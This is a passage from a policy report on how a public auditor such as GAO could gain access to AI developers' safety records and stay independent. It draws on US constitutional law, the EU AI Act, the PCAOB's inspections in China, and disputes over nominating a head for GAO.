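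The Patel ruling helps an auditor who works from documents. Los Angeles had made it a crime for a hotel to refuse to show police its guest register, and the Court objected because a hotel had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing punishment. Section 716 gives a company that chance, since nobody can punish the company until a judge has considered GAO's subpoena. An AI statute that used the same procedure for logs and test results should therefore survive.

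Physical inspections need more care. Under the 1975 energy law, GAO staff may enter business premises at reasonable times after presenting credentials and a written notice. Congress wrote that law three years before the Barlow's decision and included no procedure for obtaining a warrant. If Congress reused the wording for AI, a developer could refuse entry to a data centre and have a good chance of winning in court. It would be safer to let a judge issue warrants based on a published plan, such as inspecting every large developer once a year. The judge could issue a warrant without notifying the company, which would allow a surprise inspection if GAO feared that someone might delete records.

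### Trade secrets and compelled speech

A developer's methods can be valuable, and a competitor would learn much from the developer's training data, code and failed experiments. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) held that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets as property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Monsanto had submitted test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides, and the agency could use the data when considering competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

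The result depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute did, and breaking that guarantee could amount to a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee before or after that period, so it could not reasonably expect secrecy for data submitted then. Even for the protected years, the remedy was compensation, and the Court did not strike down the programme.

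An AI auditor could avoid most of this difficulty by not publishing what it reads. Monsanto complained that competitors would benefit from its data, but a GAO auditor who examines a training log and reports only whether it supports a safety claim does not give the log to anyone. The main weakness is that Section 716 does not allow GAO to withhold information from Congress, and a committee that received a developer's secrets might release them. Under the energy law, material that GAO obtains for a committee becomes that committee's property, and congressional rules and other law govern its disclosure. An AI statute could let committee members read sensitive records at GAO's offices without taking copies.

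Warning developers that some material will become public would also help, though perhaps less than the Monsanto case suggests. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute over a raisin programme, the Supreme Court described pesticide registration as a special government benefit and said that selling raisins was not one. An AI developer needs no federal licence to sell its model, so it could argue that it had received nothing in return for its secrets. A court might then order the government to pay compensation if it published them.

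The First Amendment is a bigger problem for laws that make developers write something. The Supreme Court has allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements in advertising, but lower courts have been wary of laws that make companies give their opinions. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Californian laws on these grounds. One, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other, challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, made online businesses assess in writing how their products might harm children.

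A law requiring each developer to estimate the chance that its model would cause a catastrophe could face the same objection. GAO's inspection of existing logs would be much less vulnerable to it, because the developer would not have to express a view. This is an advantage of the audit model over disclosure rules, and a reason to have the auditor write the assessment.

### Britain

The UK National Audit Office has strong rights of access, mainly to government files. Under the National Audit Act 1983, the Comptroller and Auditor General can demand any document in a public body's custody or under its control that is reasonably needed to examine whether the body has used its resources economically, efficiently and effectively. For audits of departmental accounts, an order made under the Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000 extends access to documents held by grant recipients and government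 contractors. Neither power covers a private developer's safety tests as such.

The office could audit the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it would find only what the institute holds. The institute relies on agreements with developers for early access to their models, and a developer could withdraw without breaking the law.

Parliament could open developers' records to an auditor with an ordinary Act, and no British court could strike the Act down. Judges could declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects business premises and property. In *Société Colas Est* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France after competition inspectors had raided companies without a judge's approval. A British AI auditor would probably comply with the Convention if it had to get a judge's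 approval before entering premises and respected commercial secrets when it published. Passing the Act would be harder politically than legally, because ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain may not want to be the first to impose such a duty.

### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in giving a regulator access to developers' records. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require providers of general-purpose models to hand over the technical documentation the Act makes them keep, and any other information needed to assess their compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

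Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can also evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. An American auditor would need roughly this access to repeat a safety test it doubted.

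Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to back these demands with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which would be much harder to ignore than $10,000 a day. Providers can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

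These powers are a limited model for public audit. The Commission uses them to enforce the Act, so its questions must concern compliance or systemic risk. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which makes it a supervisor with a stake in its own earlier decisions. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, has no comparable right to examine a model, but it can examine how well the Commission uses its powers, much as GAO did with the bank regulators. The Commission may also be unable to make a company outside Europe comply, since the model, the logs and the staff may all be in California.

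### What California and New York make developers disclose

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework like the one in the Illinois law. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the office regular nonpublic summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

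New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law gives a public auditor the right to read a developer's files.

A published framework would still make an auditor's work easier by supplying criteria, and a published risk summary would give the auditor claims to compare with the underlying tests. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep the complete version for five years. If Congress gave GAO access to those versions, GAO could check whether a developer had removed only what the law allows or had also removed embarrassing results.

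### What would settle the question

The American case rests on decisions about contractors and public programmes, and on an energy law that companies obeyed in its early years without GAO having to issue a subpoena. The question would be firmly settled only if Congress passed a statute covering developers that receive no public money, a developer refused to comply, and an appeal court ruled on the refusal. The best test would be a narrow demand, such as one for the logs behind a single published safety claim, because the size of the request would not distract the court from deciding whether Congress can open a private AI company's files. Access to weights and data centres would probably need separate rulings.

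In Europe, the first contested demand under Article 92 would show how much technical access the Court of Justice will allow. Congress could learn sooner and at less risk by putting a wider access clause into the next large AI contracts and asking GAO to use it. If developers signed, GAO would find out within a year or two whether the developers' records were good enough to audit. If developers gave up the contracts instead, Congress would know it needed a statute.

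## Developers abroad: what can be done without a treaty

The leading developers are in a few countries, mainly the United States and China. A court in San Francisco can order an American developer to hand over its logs, but it has no power over the offices of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer based in Hangzhou. To examine all the leading developers, an auditor would need a treaty between their governments or some other way to make foreign companies open their files.

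### The case for a treaty

Domestic audits may slow a country's developers without slowing their foreign rivals. If an American audit exposed a fault and the developer spent three months repairing it, a Chinese competitor could use the time to catch up. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites Vice President Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Officials in Beijing have the same reason to doubt Washington. Neither government is likely to accept a report from the other's national auditor, because it could not see the underlying evidence. A treaty could give each government the right to check for itself.

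The usual model is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors count and measure it and compare the results with the state's records. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they also take environmental samples and use satellite images. If doubts remain, the IAEA can call for a special inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the bargain behind the system. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, while the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share civilian technology.

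*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies similar ideas to AI. It goes much further than audit because it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt dangerous AI development. Barnett and Abeyta describe a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Members would gather their AI chips into data centres that the others could check. The institute expects large centres to be easy to verify, since intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. An international technical body would help oversee the collection of chips from smaller centres. The draft cites the START I treaty on nuclear missiles, which led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

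To enforce such limits, inspectors would need to enter declared data centres, count the chips, and find out what they had been used for. They would also need to visit places where they suspected a state had hidden chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a way to do part of this. States would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate centre, verified by both sides, that could check a developer's work without revealing the underlying data. The Initiative thought this possible within a few years, given serious effort. Until then, inspectors with wide physical access could make up for some of the missing technology.

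The parties would also have to decide whose inspectors to admit. An Uppsala University study of past treaties (2026) found that states most often inspect each other directly, while others create a new organisation for the purpose or delegate the work to an existing one. The researchers suggest that an AI treaty might need to combine these approaches.

Nuclear safeguards are a better guide to counting chips than to auditing safety claims. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors use physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. Experts have no equally accepted way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI model before it happens. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that inspectors can verify nuclear material without being as capable as the people they inspect, but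 cannot verify AI capabilities that way. Inspectors might therefore confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without being able to tell whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The nuclear bargain also fits AI badly. The IAEA has its widest rights in states that have given up nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept its inspections only at civilian sites they have offered, and the United States and China would be in much the same position in an AI treaty. Even in other states, inspectors need the government's consent to enter. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

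AI developers could produce several generations of models in the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. START I followed nine years of talks, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It. Still, some preparation can start now. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the United States to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

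That same month, leading Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting commission that advises the US Congress on China (Razdan, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, 2026). Wang Su's *The Uninvited Inspectors* (2026), published on a Chinese news site, mocked the visitors. The refusal shows that Chinese companies feel free to turn away American officials who have nothing to offer them. Beijing might treat inspectors under an agreed scheme differently, because this commission had recently urged tighter controls on technology exports.

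### How American inspectors got into China's audit files

The United States has already obtained access to accounting firms in China without a treaty. The 2002 law that created the PCAOB, the US board that polices private auditors, also covers foreign accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. *Financial Statement Auditors*, a 2025 speech by PCAOB board member George Botic, says lawmakers feared that exempting these firms would open a significant loophole. A Shanghai firm that audits a company listed in New York must therefore let the board inspect its working papers, which record the evidence the auditors gathered and the checks they made.

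Chinese authorities would not allow this without a cooperation agreement and a chance to review the papers before the PCAOB saw them. Many countries have similar legal requirements, and the PCAOB had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, according to the board's report, quoted in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021). With China, it either failed to reach an agreement or could not get the authorities to carry one out. Beijing cited national security and confidentiality. Mainland China and Hong Kong eventually became the only holdouts, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

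The dispute became urgent in April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. In December that year Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's securities if a foreign government prevented full inspections of the company's audit firm for three years in a row. According to the SEC, affected companies would first have to make disclosures in their annual reports.

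In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) formally found that it could not inspect fully in mainland China or Hong Kong. Over 13 months, 15 firms there had signed the audits of 191 companies, which together were worth about $1.9 trillion on stock markets worldwide. Beijing could go on refusing full inspections, but the threat meant that Chinese companies would lose money if it did.

On 26 August 2022, 20 months after the law passed, the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The board set three tests of complete access:

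- it alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine;
- its inspectors see complete working papers and can keep what they need;
- they can question anyone who worked on the audits.

The two sides described the deal differently. The Chinese securities regulator said American inspectors would obtain papers through Chinese authorities, who would also take part in interviews. Whether that amounts to complete access depends on what the Chinese officials do in practice.

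To test whether Chinese authorities would allow full inspections, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. It deliberately included audits of large state-owned companies and others that Beijing had treated as sensitive. According to the PCAOB (2022), Chinese authorities withheld nothing, met both deadlines for transferring documents, and produced witnesses on the dates the board proposed. In December 2022 the board withdrew its finding of obstruction, and Congress cut the period of obstruction that triggers delisting from three years to two.

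The PCAOB's inspectors found that the auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their work in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. The PCAOB had found similar problems in first inspections in other countries. In November 2023 it fined three firms and four people in China a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. By September 2025 it was in its fourth year of inspections and had reported critical findings at every firm it had inspected there.

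The access may now be weakening. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins said the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). He told senators the board would check whether there was "robust access by competent auditors operating under our rules" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026).

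Botic had raised a related concern about Chinese companies that use audit firms outside China. In 2025, about 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States by September, and most of them used such firms. The delisting law applies when a government obstructs inspection of the audit firm. A Chinese company with an auditor in Singapore could therefore keep its listing even if Beijing again blocked inspections of audit firms in China. The PCAOB could still read the auditor's papers, but the company's own records would remain in China.

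Inspections were continuing in October 2026, when PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis watched some of them in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that this was the first visit to mainland China by a head of the board. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) treated the visit as an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement. The board had no finding of obstruction in force in late 2025. PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* states that the board must consider at least once a year whether to make one.

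### Access as the price of a market

The PCAOB got access to audit files in China without ever acquiring a right to enter the country. Congress made that access a condition of listing on US exchanges, which Chinese companies wanted, and the Chinese government decided that the listings were worth granting it. The United States uses the same method for medicines and exported chips, and the European Union uses it for AI.

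The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't force a factory in India to admit its inspectors. But since 2012, American law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, limits or refuses an inspection, and the FDA can stop adulterated drugs at the border. A manufacturer that wants American customers therefore has a strong reason to allow inspections.

Even so, foreign inspections have often been weaker than those at home. In 2007 and 2008 contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, came from a Chinese plant that the FDA had never inspected because it had confused the plant with another of a similar name. Officials linked the drug to dozens of American deaths. GAO told Congress in 2019 that the FDA generally gave foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice, while its visits to American plants were almost always unannounced. FDA inspectors abroad also sometimes relied on translators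 supplied by the plant. In 2025 the FDA promised more surprise visits to foreign plants.

An AI auditor would face the same problems with notice and language. It could also be reluctant to use its main sanction, a ban, against a foreign model that its government's hospitals or ministries depended on. The FDA has similarly let in some drugs from banned factories because it feared shortages.

The EU's AI Act already applies this method to AI developers. It covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one with no office in Europe. A provider based outside the EU must first appoint a representative there, who keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can demand documents from foreign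 providers and evaluate their models, just as it can with European providers.

A fine may be hard to collect from a company with no European assets, so the Commission's power to order a model off the market is the stronger sanction.

A country that supplies something can also demand access in return. The US Commerce Department sends officials to check that foreign buyers of controlled American goods are using them as promised. Since October 2022, it has been able to restrict exports to a company whose government keeps preventing these checks.

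*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers how the department could check AI chips. On-site visits are already established but invasive. A less invasive method would time a chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. These checks show where the chips are, and some can show who has them, but an auditor would also need to know what the owner trained on them and whether its safety claims were true. The paper suggests that experience with export checks could prepare for wider AI agreements.

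A law that made AI audits a condition of sale could copy the PCAOB's three tests. A foreign developer would be allowed to sell its models only if the auditor could choose which models and safety claims to examine, read the complete logs, and question the engineers who ran the tests.

### Where market pressure fails

Such a law would miss models that are never for sale. A developer might keep its most capable model for its own research and sell a weaker one abroad. The recitals to the AI Act say that a model does not count as placed on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An auditor could demand information about internal models as a condition of selling the public one, but only if the legislature wrote that power into the law. A developer might also give up foreign sales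 to protect its most valuable secrets.

Some companies can leave the market. Intelligize's *U.S. and China Finally Have an Audit Agreement, or Do They?* recounts that five of China's largest state-run companies announced days before the 2022 protocol that they would give up their New York listings. Those companies had state backing and may have had the most to hide, so the threat of delisting may have worked least well on the companies that most needed inspection.

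Developers that publish their models' weights are harder still to exclude. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on their own computers. A ban on sales can reduce a developer's income, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

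A government can also forbid its companies to cooperate. China's Securities Law bars companies from giving foreign regulators documents about securities business without official consent, and its Data Security Law similarly restricts data that foreign courts or law enforcement agencies request. A Chinese developer that received an American or European demand could truthfully reply that complying would be illegal. The PCAOB obtained documents covered by the Securities Law only because Beijing consented.

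The United States could block access too. If the Commerce Department reimposed its June 2026 licence requirement for foreign users of Anthropic's models, a European auditor might need American permission to test a model even if Anthropic was willing to give it access.

State secrets would be the hardest material for a foreign auditor to obtain. The PCAOB reads an accounting firm's papers, which record an audit of statements the company publishes anyway. Training logs and model weights are more sensitive because they can reveal how to build the product, and some models have military uses. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Trade sanctions are unlikely to persuade the United States or China to show a foreign auditor a model built for its armed forces.

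### What national auditors could do together

National auditors already work across borders through INTOSAI, their voluntary international association, without a treaty or coercion. Its common standards help an auditor in one country understand how a colleague in another reached a conclusion. In peer reviews, one SAI invites others to examine its methods. They agree on the scope in writing, and the reviewers then read files, interview staff and report to the SAI that invited them. Norway's audit office has led such reviews of GAO.

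In a parallel audit, several SAIs examine the same subject at about the same time, each in its own country and under its own law, so none needs a right to enter another country. In the mid-2010s, audit offices in about a dozen Latin American countries, led by Brazil's, examined more than a thousand nature reserves and other protected areas. They used common indicators, such as whether an area had enough staff and a management plan, and mapped the results so that readers could compare countries.

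Parallel audits could also suit AI developers, but each country would first have to pass a law giving its auditors access to the developers based there. American, British and French auditors, for example, could then agree on criteria and test the same kind of safety claim at the same time. They could compare findings without exchanging logs or weights, and review each other's methods. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have already written joint guidance on auditing the machine-learning systems that governments use.

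China is the difficult case. Its National Audit Office works under the premier, and since 2018 a Communist Party commission led by Xi Jinping has directed national audit work. If the office reported that a Chinese developer's safety claims were sound, American officials would have little reason to believe it. A peer review of the office would not help much, because the office could decline one or agree only to a narrow one.

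Auditors from different countries can cooperate more easily when they audit a body that belongs to none of them. In 2020 China began a six-year term on the UN Board of Auditors, where three national auditors share the audit of UN bodies. This shows that Chinese auditors can work to common standards with foreign colleagues when all the governments involved have accepted the audit. For AI, they might start by agreeing with American auditors on which logs developers should keep and how to protect them from alteration. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and inspectors under a later treaty would have better records to examine.

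### What would settle the dispute

The PCAOB's review of its access in China should provide the next evidence. If the new board found that Chinese officials had steered its choices or withheld papers, the best precedent for access without a treaty would look much weaker.

The European Commission could check whether market pressure is enough to get access by asking a Chinese AI provider with many paying customers in Europe for the logs behind one published safety test. If the provider handed over complete logs and the AI Office could reproduce the result, market pressure would have worked for at least one model on sale. If the Chinese government forbade the transfer and the provider left Europe, any further access would require an agreement between governments.

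Models used only inside a company would need a different test, because a company that sells nothing abroad can't be threatened with losing access to a foreign market. The United States and China could each admit the other's inspectors to one civilian data centre and let them check a declared training run. If they could not agree on even one visit each, they would be unlikely to agree soon on a treaty with wider inspection rights.

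## What keeps an auditor independent, and what has failed

An auditor that has read a developer's logs must still be free to report what it found. It will be less free if someone with a stake in the result can choose its head, end its appointment, cut its budget, withhold its reports or decide whether it gets paid. For a public auditor this pressure usually comes from the government, and for a private one from its client. A government could press a public auditor of AI developers to be either too lenient or too harsh, because it may want to protect a successful national company or punish one that has opposed it.

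### How GAO gets its head

The President nominates the Comptroller General, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. The term lasts 15 years, longer than any president can serve, and it cannot be renewed, so the holder has no reason to seek the White House's favor to win a second term.

Congress tried to make the choice of GAO chief bipartisan with a 1980 law. When the post is vacant, the law creates a commission of ten congressional leaders, which must send the President at least three names. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak 2026) lists the members as the Speaker of the House, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, the Senate's president pro tempore, and the chair and senior minority-party member of each chamber's main oversight committee. A party that controls both chambers holds six of the ten seats.

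The commission has conducted three searches, and only the first went smoothly. In 1981 it agreed on eight candidates, and President Reagan nominated one of them, Charles Bowsher. After Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the members interviewed candidates for months without agreeing. Each party sent President Clinton its own list, and Clinton had his own. He chose David Walker, the one candidate on all three. The Senate confirmed Walker more than two years after Bowsher left.

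Walker resigned in March 2008, and the next commission interviewed about 20 people but split over whom to recommend. According to The Washington Times (2010), Democrats sent President Obama four names, three of which Republicans supported. Obama nominated one of those three, Gene Dodaro, the acting head. Roll Call's *Lieberman, Collins Give Warm Response to GAO Nominee* (2010) describes a friendly hearing in November 2010, with support from both parties.

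The commission has usually failed to agree on a list, but each search has ended with a person both parties could accept, after a long period under an acting head. The law also has a gap that nobody had exploited before 2026. It doesn't require the President to choose from the commission's list, and it sets no penalty if the commission never meets.

### The Ueland nomination

Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, amid what Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) called a clash with the White House. Before leaving, he appointed his deputy, Orice Williams Brown, acting Comptroller General. GAO's *Orice W. Brown Biography* (2026) said she would serve until the Senate confirmed a successor "from a list of candidates proposed by the Congress".

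No such list existed when Republicans lost the Senate in the November 2026 midterms, though they would keep control until January. On the afternoon of 11 November, Republican staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee asked some Democratic offices to suggest candidates by 8 a.m. the next day. Leading Democrats called the process a "sham", according to *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026).

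The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the two parties had also submitted separate lists under Obama. He was right about the lists, and Dodaro's hearing also took place between an election and the new Congress. But in 2010 the parties submitted their lists after more than a year of applications and interviews, while in 2026 the commission did not meet at all. Walker, who had held the job for almost ten years, warned that bypassing the commission would damage the credibility of whoever got the post.

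On 16 November Trump nominated Eric Ueland to head GAO. Ueland is deputy director for management at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the agency GAO has clashed with most. GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke a 1974 law by withholding money that Congress had approved. In September 2026 it said Trump had acted illegally by cancelling $810 million of spending without Congress's approval. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak 2026) reports that OMB's director, Russell Vought, called GAO "hyper partisan". The administration argues more broadly that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over the executive.

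Ueland would therefore have to judge decisions he had helped make. He would also be the only official who could sue OMB on Congress's behalf, which worried Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator.

At his hearing on 19 November, Ueland told senators, "I'm not here as a plant." He promised to oversee the administration he had served and said he'd had little discussion with Vought about his interest in the job (Heckman and Newhouse, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*, 2026). Senator John Curtis, a Republican who had thought the choice too partisan, said he would vote yes after Ueland gave him clear commitments on independence. But Tillis still doubted that Ueland could resist pressure from the people who had put him forward, saying, "I just can't imagine that he could withstand the pressure" (Talking Points Memo, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*, 2026).

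Curtis said he would use his oversight powers to hold Ueland to his word. Those powers are weaker after confirmation. A senator can vote against a nominee for any reason, but Congress can remove a Comptroller General only on narrow grounds, and a broken promise to be impartial would be hard to prove.

The committee approved Ueland on 1 December by eight votes to seven, along party lines. The Senate leadership had hoped to confirm him in a single vote with other nominees, but dropped him from the group after Tillis objected. Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026) reports that on 4 December Tillis also refused to let the Senate speed up a separate vote. Republicans would have to spend some of their few remaining December sittings on Ueland or let the nomination lapse. *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman,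 2026) reports that Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who takes over the committee in January, plans to look for a candidate both parties can support, and that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has committed his party to a bipartisan process.

Some of GAO's critics also want it to work better. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* complains that Congress told GAO in 2024 to start attaching timeframes to its new recommendations, but GAO expected to begin only in 2026. It also faults GAO for estimating possible savings of $106 billion to $208 billion without listing all the recommendations behind them. These problems don't justify skipping the commission, because it could have recommended an outsider, who might fix them faster than a career insider.

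The episode shows a weakness in giving an AI auditor a single head with a long term, since the term that protects a good Comptroller General would also protect a compliant one. Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head* (2026) argues that confirming Ueland would put GAO's independence at risk for 15 years. Someone confirmed in December 2026 could stay until December 2041, while GAO decided whether to examine the Commerce Department's sudden controls on Anthropic's models, or how any later administration treated a favoured developer.

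Britain's rule is harder to bypass. The prime minister can propose a Comptroller and Auditor General only with the agreement of the chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, who by convention belongs to the opposition. The holder serves a single ten-year term. Congress could not easily copy this, because the Constitution lets the President choose nominees. The Senate could, however, adopt a rule against considering any nominee until the commission had met and reported. A majority could still waive the rule, but would have to do so openly. A three-member board like Japan's would also help.

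### Removal, and the ways round it

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, has unusually strong protection against dismissal. Congress can remove a Comptroller General by impeachment or, after notice and a hearing, by joint resolution. The resolution must cite permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude, and it needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The President cannot start or complete a removal alone, and Congress has never removed a Comptroller General.

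In 1920 President Wilson vetoed the first version of the law that created GAO because it let Congress remove the Comptroller General without the President's involvement. The version that became law in 1921 instead required a joint resolution for removal, which a president can veto.

Elsewhere, governments have removed auditors without formally dismissing them. Ghana's constitution protects its Auditor-General much as it protects a judge. In the summer of 2020, President Akufo-Addo told the Auditor-General, Daniel Domelevo, to take 123 working days of accumulated leave, and extended this to 167 days when Domelevo objected. A deputy ran the office while he was away. When Domelevo returned in March 2021, officials disputed his date of birth and told him he had already passed the retirement age, and he left at once. In May 2023, more than two years after he left, Ghana's Supreme Court ruled that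 the leave order had been unconstitutional.

In November 2021, Sierra Leone's president suspended Auditor-General Lara Taylor-Pearce shortly before her office was due to publish its annual report. A tribunal of judges considered allegations of misconduct, and parliament approved her removal in December 2024. Even if the tribunal had cleared her, she would have lost about three years of a term meant to be secure.

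Ghana shows how far an audit office's independence in practice can fall short of its independence in law (IDI calls these de facto and de jure independence). The global survey of SAI independence has recorded a third consecutive decline, which suggests that Ghana and Sierra Leone are not isolated cases. Such surveys rely largely on self-reporting by audit offices, and an office under heavy pressure may be reluctant to report it, so independence may be weaker than the survey indicates.

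A law creating an AI auditor should therefore restrict suspension and compulsory leave for its head as tightly as dismissal. It should require the head's retirement date to be set in writing at appointment. It should also let the deputy finish and publish any audit already under way, so that a government gains less by suspending or removing the head.

### Congress or the President

In the United States, an auditor's place in the government determines who can dismiss its head and what the auditor may do. The main case on this is *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986).

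In 1985 Congress passed a law that set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the forecast deficit was too large, the White House and congressional budget offices would estimate the cuts needed. The Comptroller General would review their figures and settle the amounts in a report to the President, who then had to order exactly those cuts. Congress chose the Comptroller General partly because both parties trusted the office to be neutral.

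The Supreme Court struck down this part of the law. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that deciding what a law requires, and giving a binding instruction on that basis, amounts to executing the law. Because the Constitution does not let Congress execute the laws it passes, and an officer whom Congress can remove answers to Congress, he concluded that the Comptroller General could not hold this power. Justice White objected in dissent that the removal power was too limited, and too dependent on the President's signature, to make the Comptroller General subservient to anyone. White's argument was more persuasive in practical terms, since Congress had never used the power. But the majority's rule stands, and in 1987 Congress gave the job of triggering the cuts to OMB.

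Under the ruling, GAO could read an AI developer's test logs, recalculate the results, and tell Congress and the public that a safety claim was false. GAO could not fine the developer, license its next model, or order it to withdraw the current one. Congress would have to give those powers to an executive agency or to the courts.

An independent commission in the executive branch could hold both kinds of power, but its members would need protection from the President, which Congress may not be able to provide. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let a president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member, without alleging any of these. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement, but that September the Supreme Court let her removal take effect while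 it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the administration argued that the Constitution lets presidents remove such officials at will.

Under the administration's reading of the law, the president could fire the head of an AI commission the day after they published a report that embarrassed the White House. Litigation offers limited protection in any case. Slaughter spent most of 2025 out of office while the courts considered her claim.

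This favours putting a US auditor under Congress, where GAO sits. In May 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, tried to assign staff to GAO, as it had to executive agencies. GAO refused, saying it belonged to the legislative branch, and the team placed no staff there.

The protection is incomplete because the president appoints the Comptroller General and might one day claim a right to dismiss one despite the 1921 law. In May 2025, Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, another presidential appointee in a body that serves Congress. That dismissal is a warning but a weak precedent, because the Librarian had no comparable statutory protection. GAO would be safest if it only examined AI developers and reported on them, because each executive task Congress adds strengthens the argument for presidential control.

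### Budgets as punishment

An auditor under Congress is vulnerable to budget cuts by Congress. The White House must by law pass on GAO's budget request unchanged, so OMB can't cut it. But in the mid-1990s, Congress reduced GAO's budget by about a quarter over two years.

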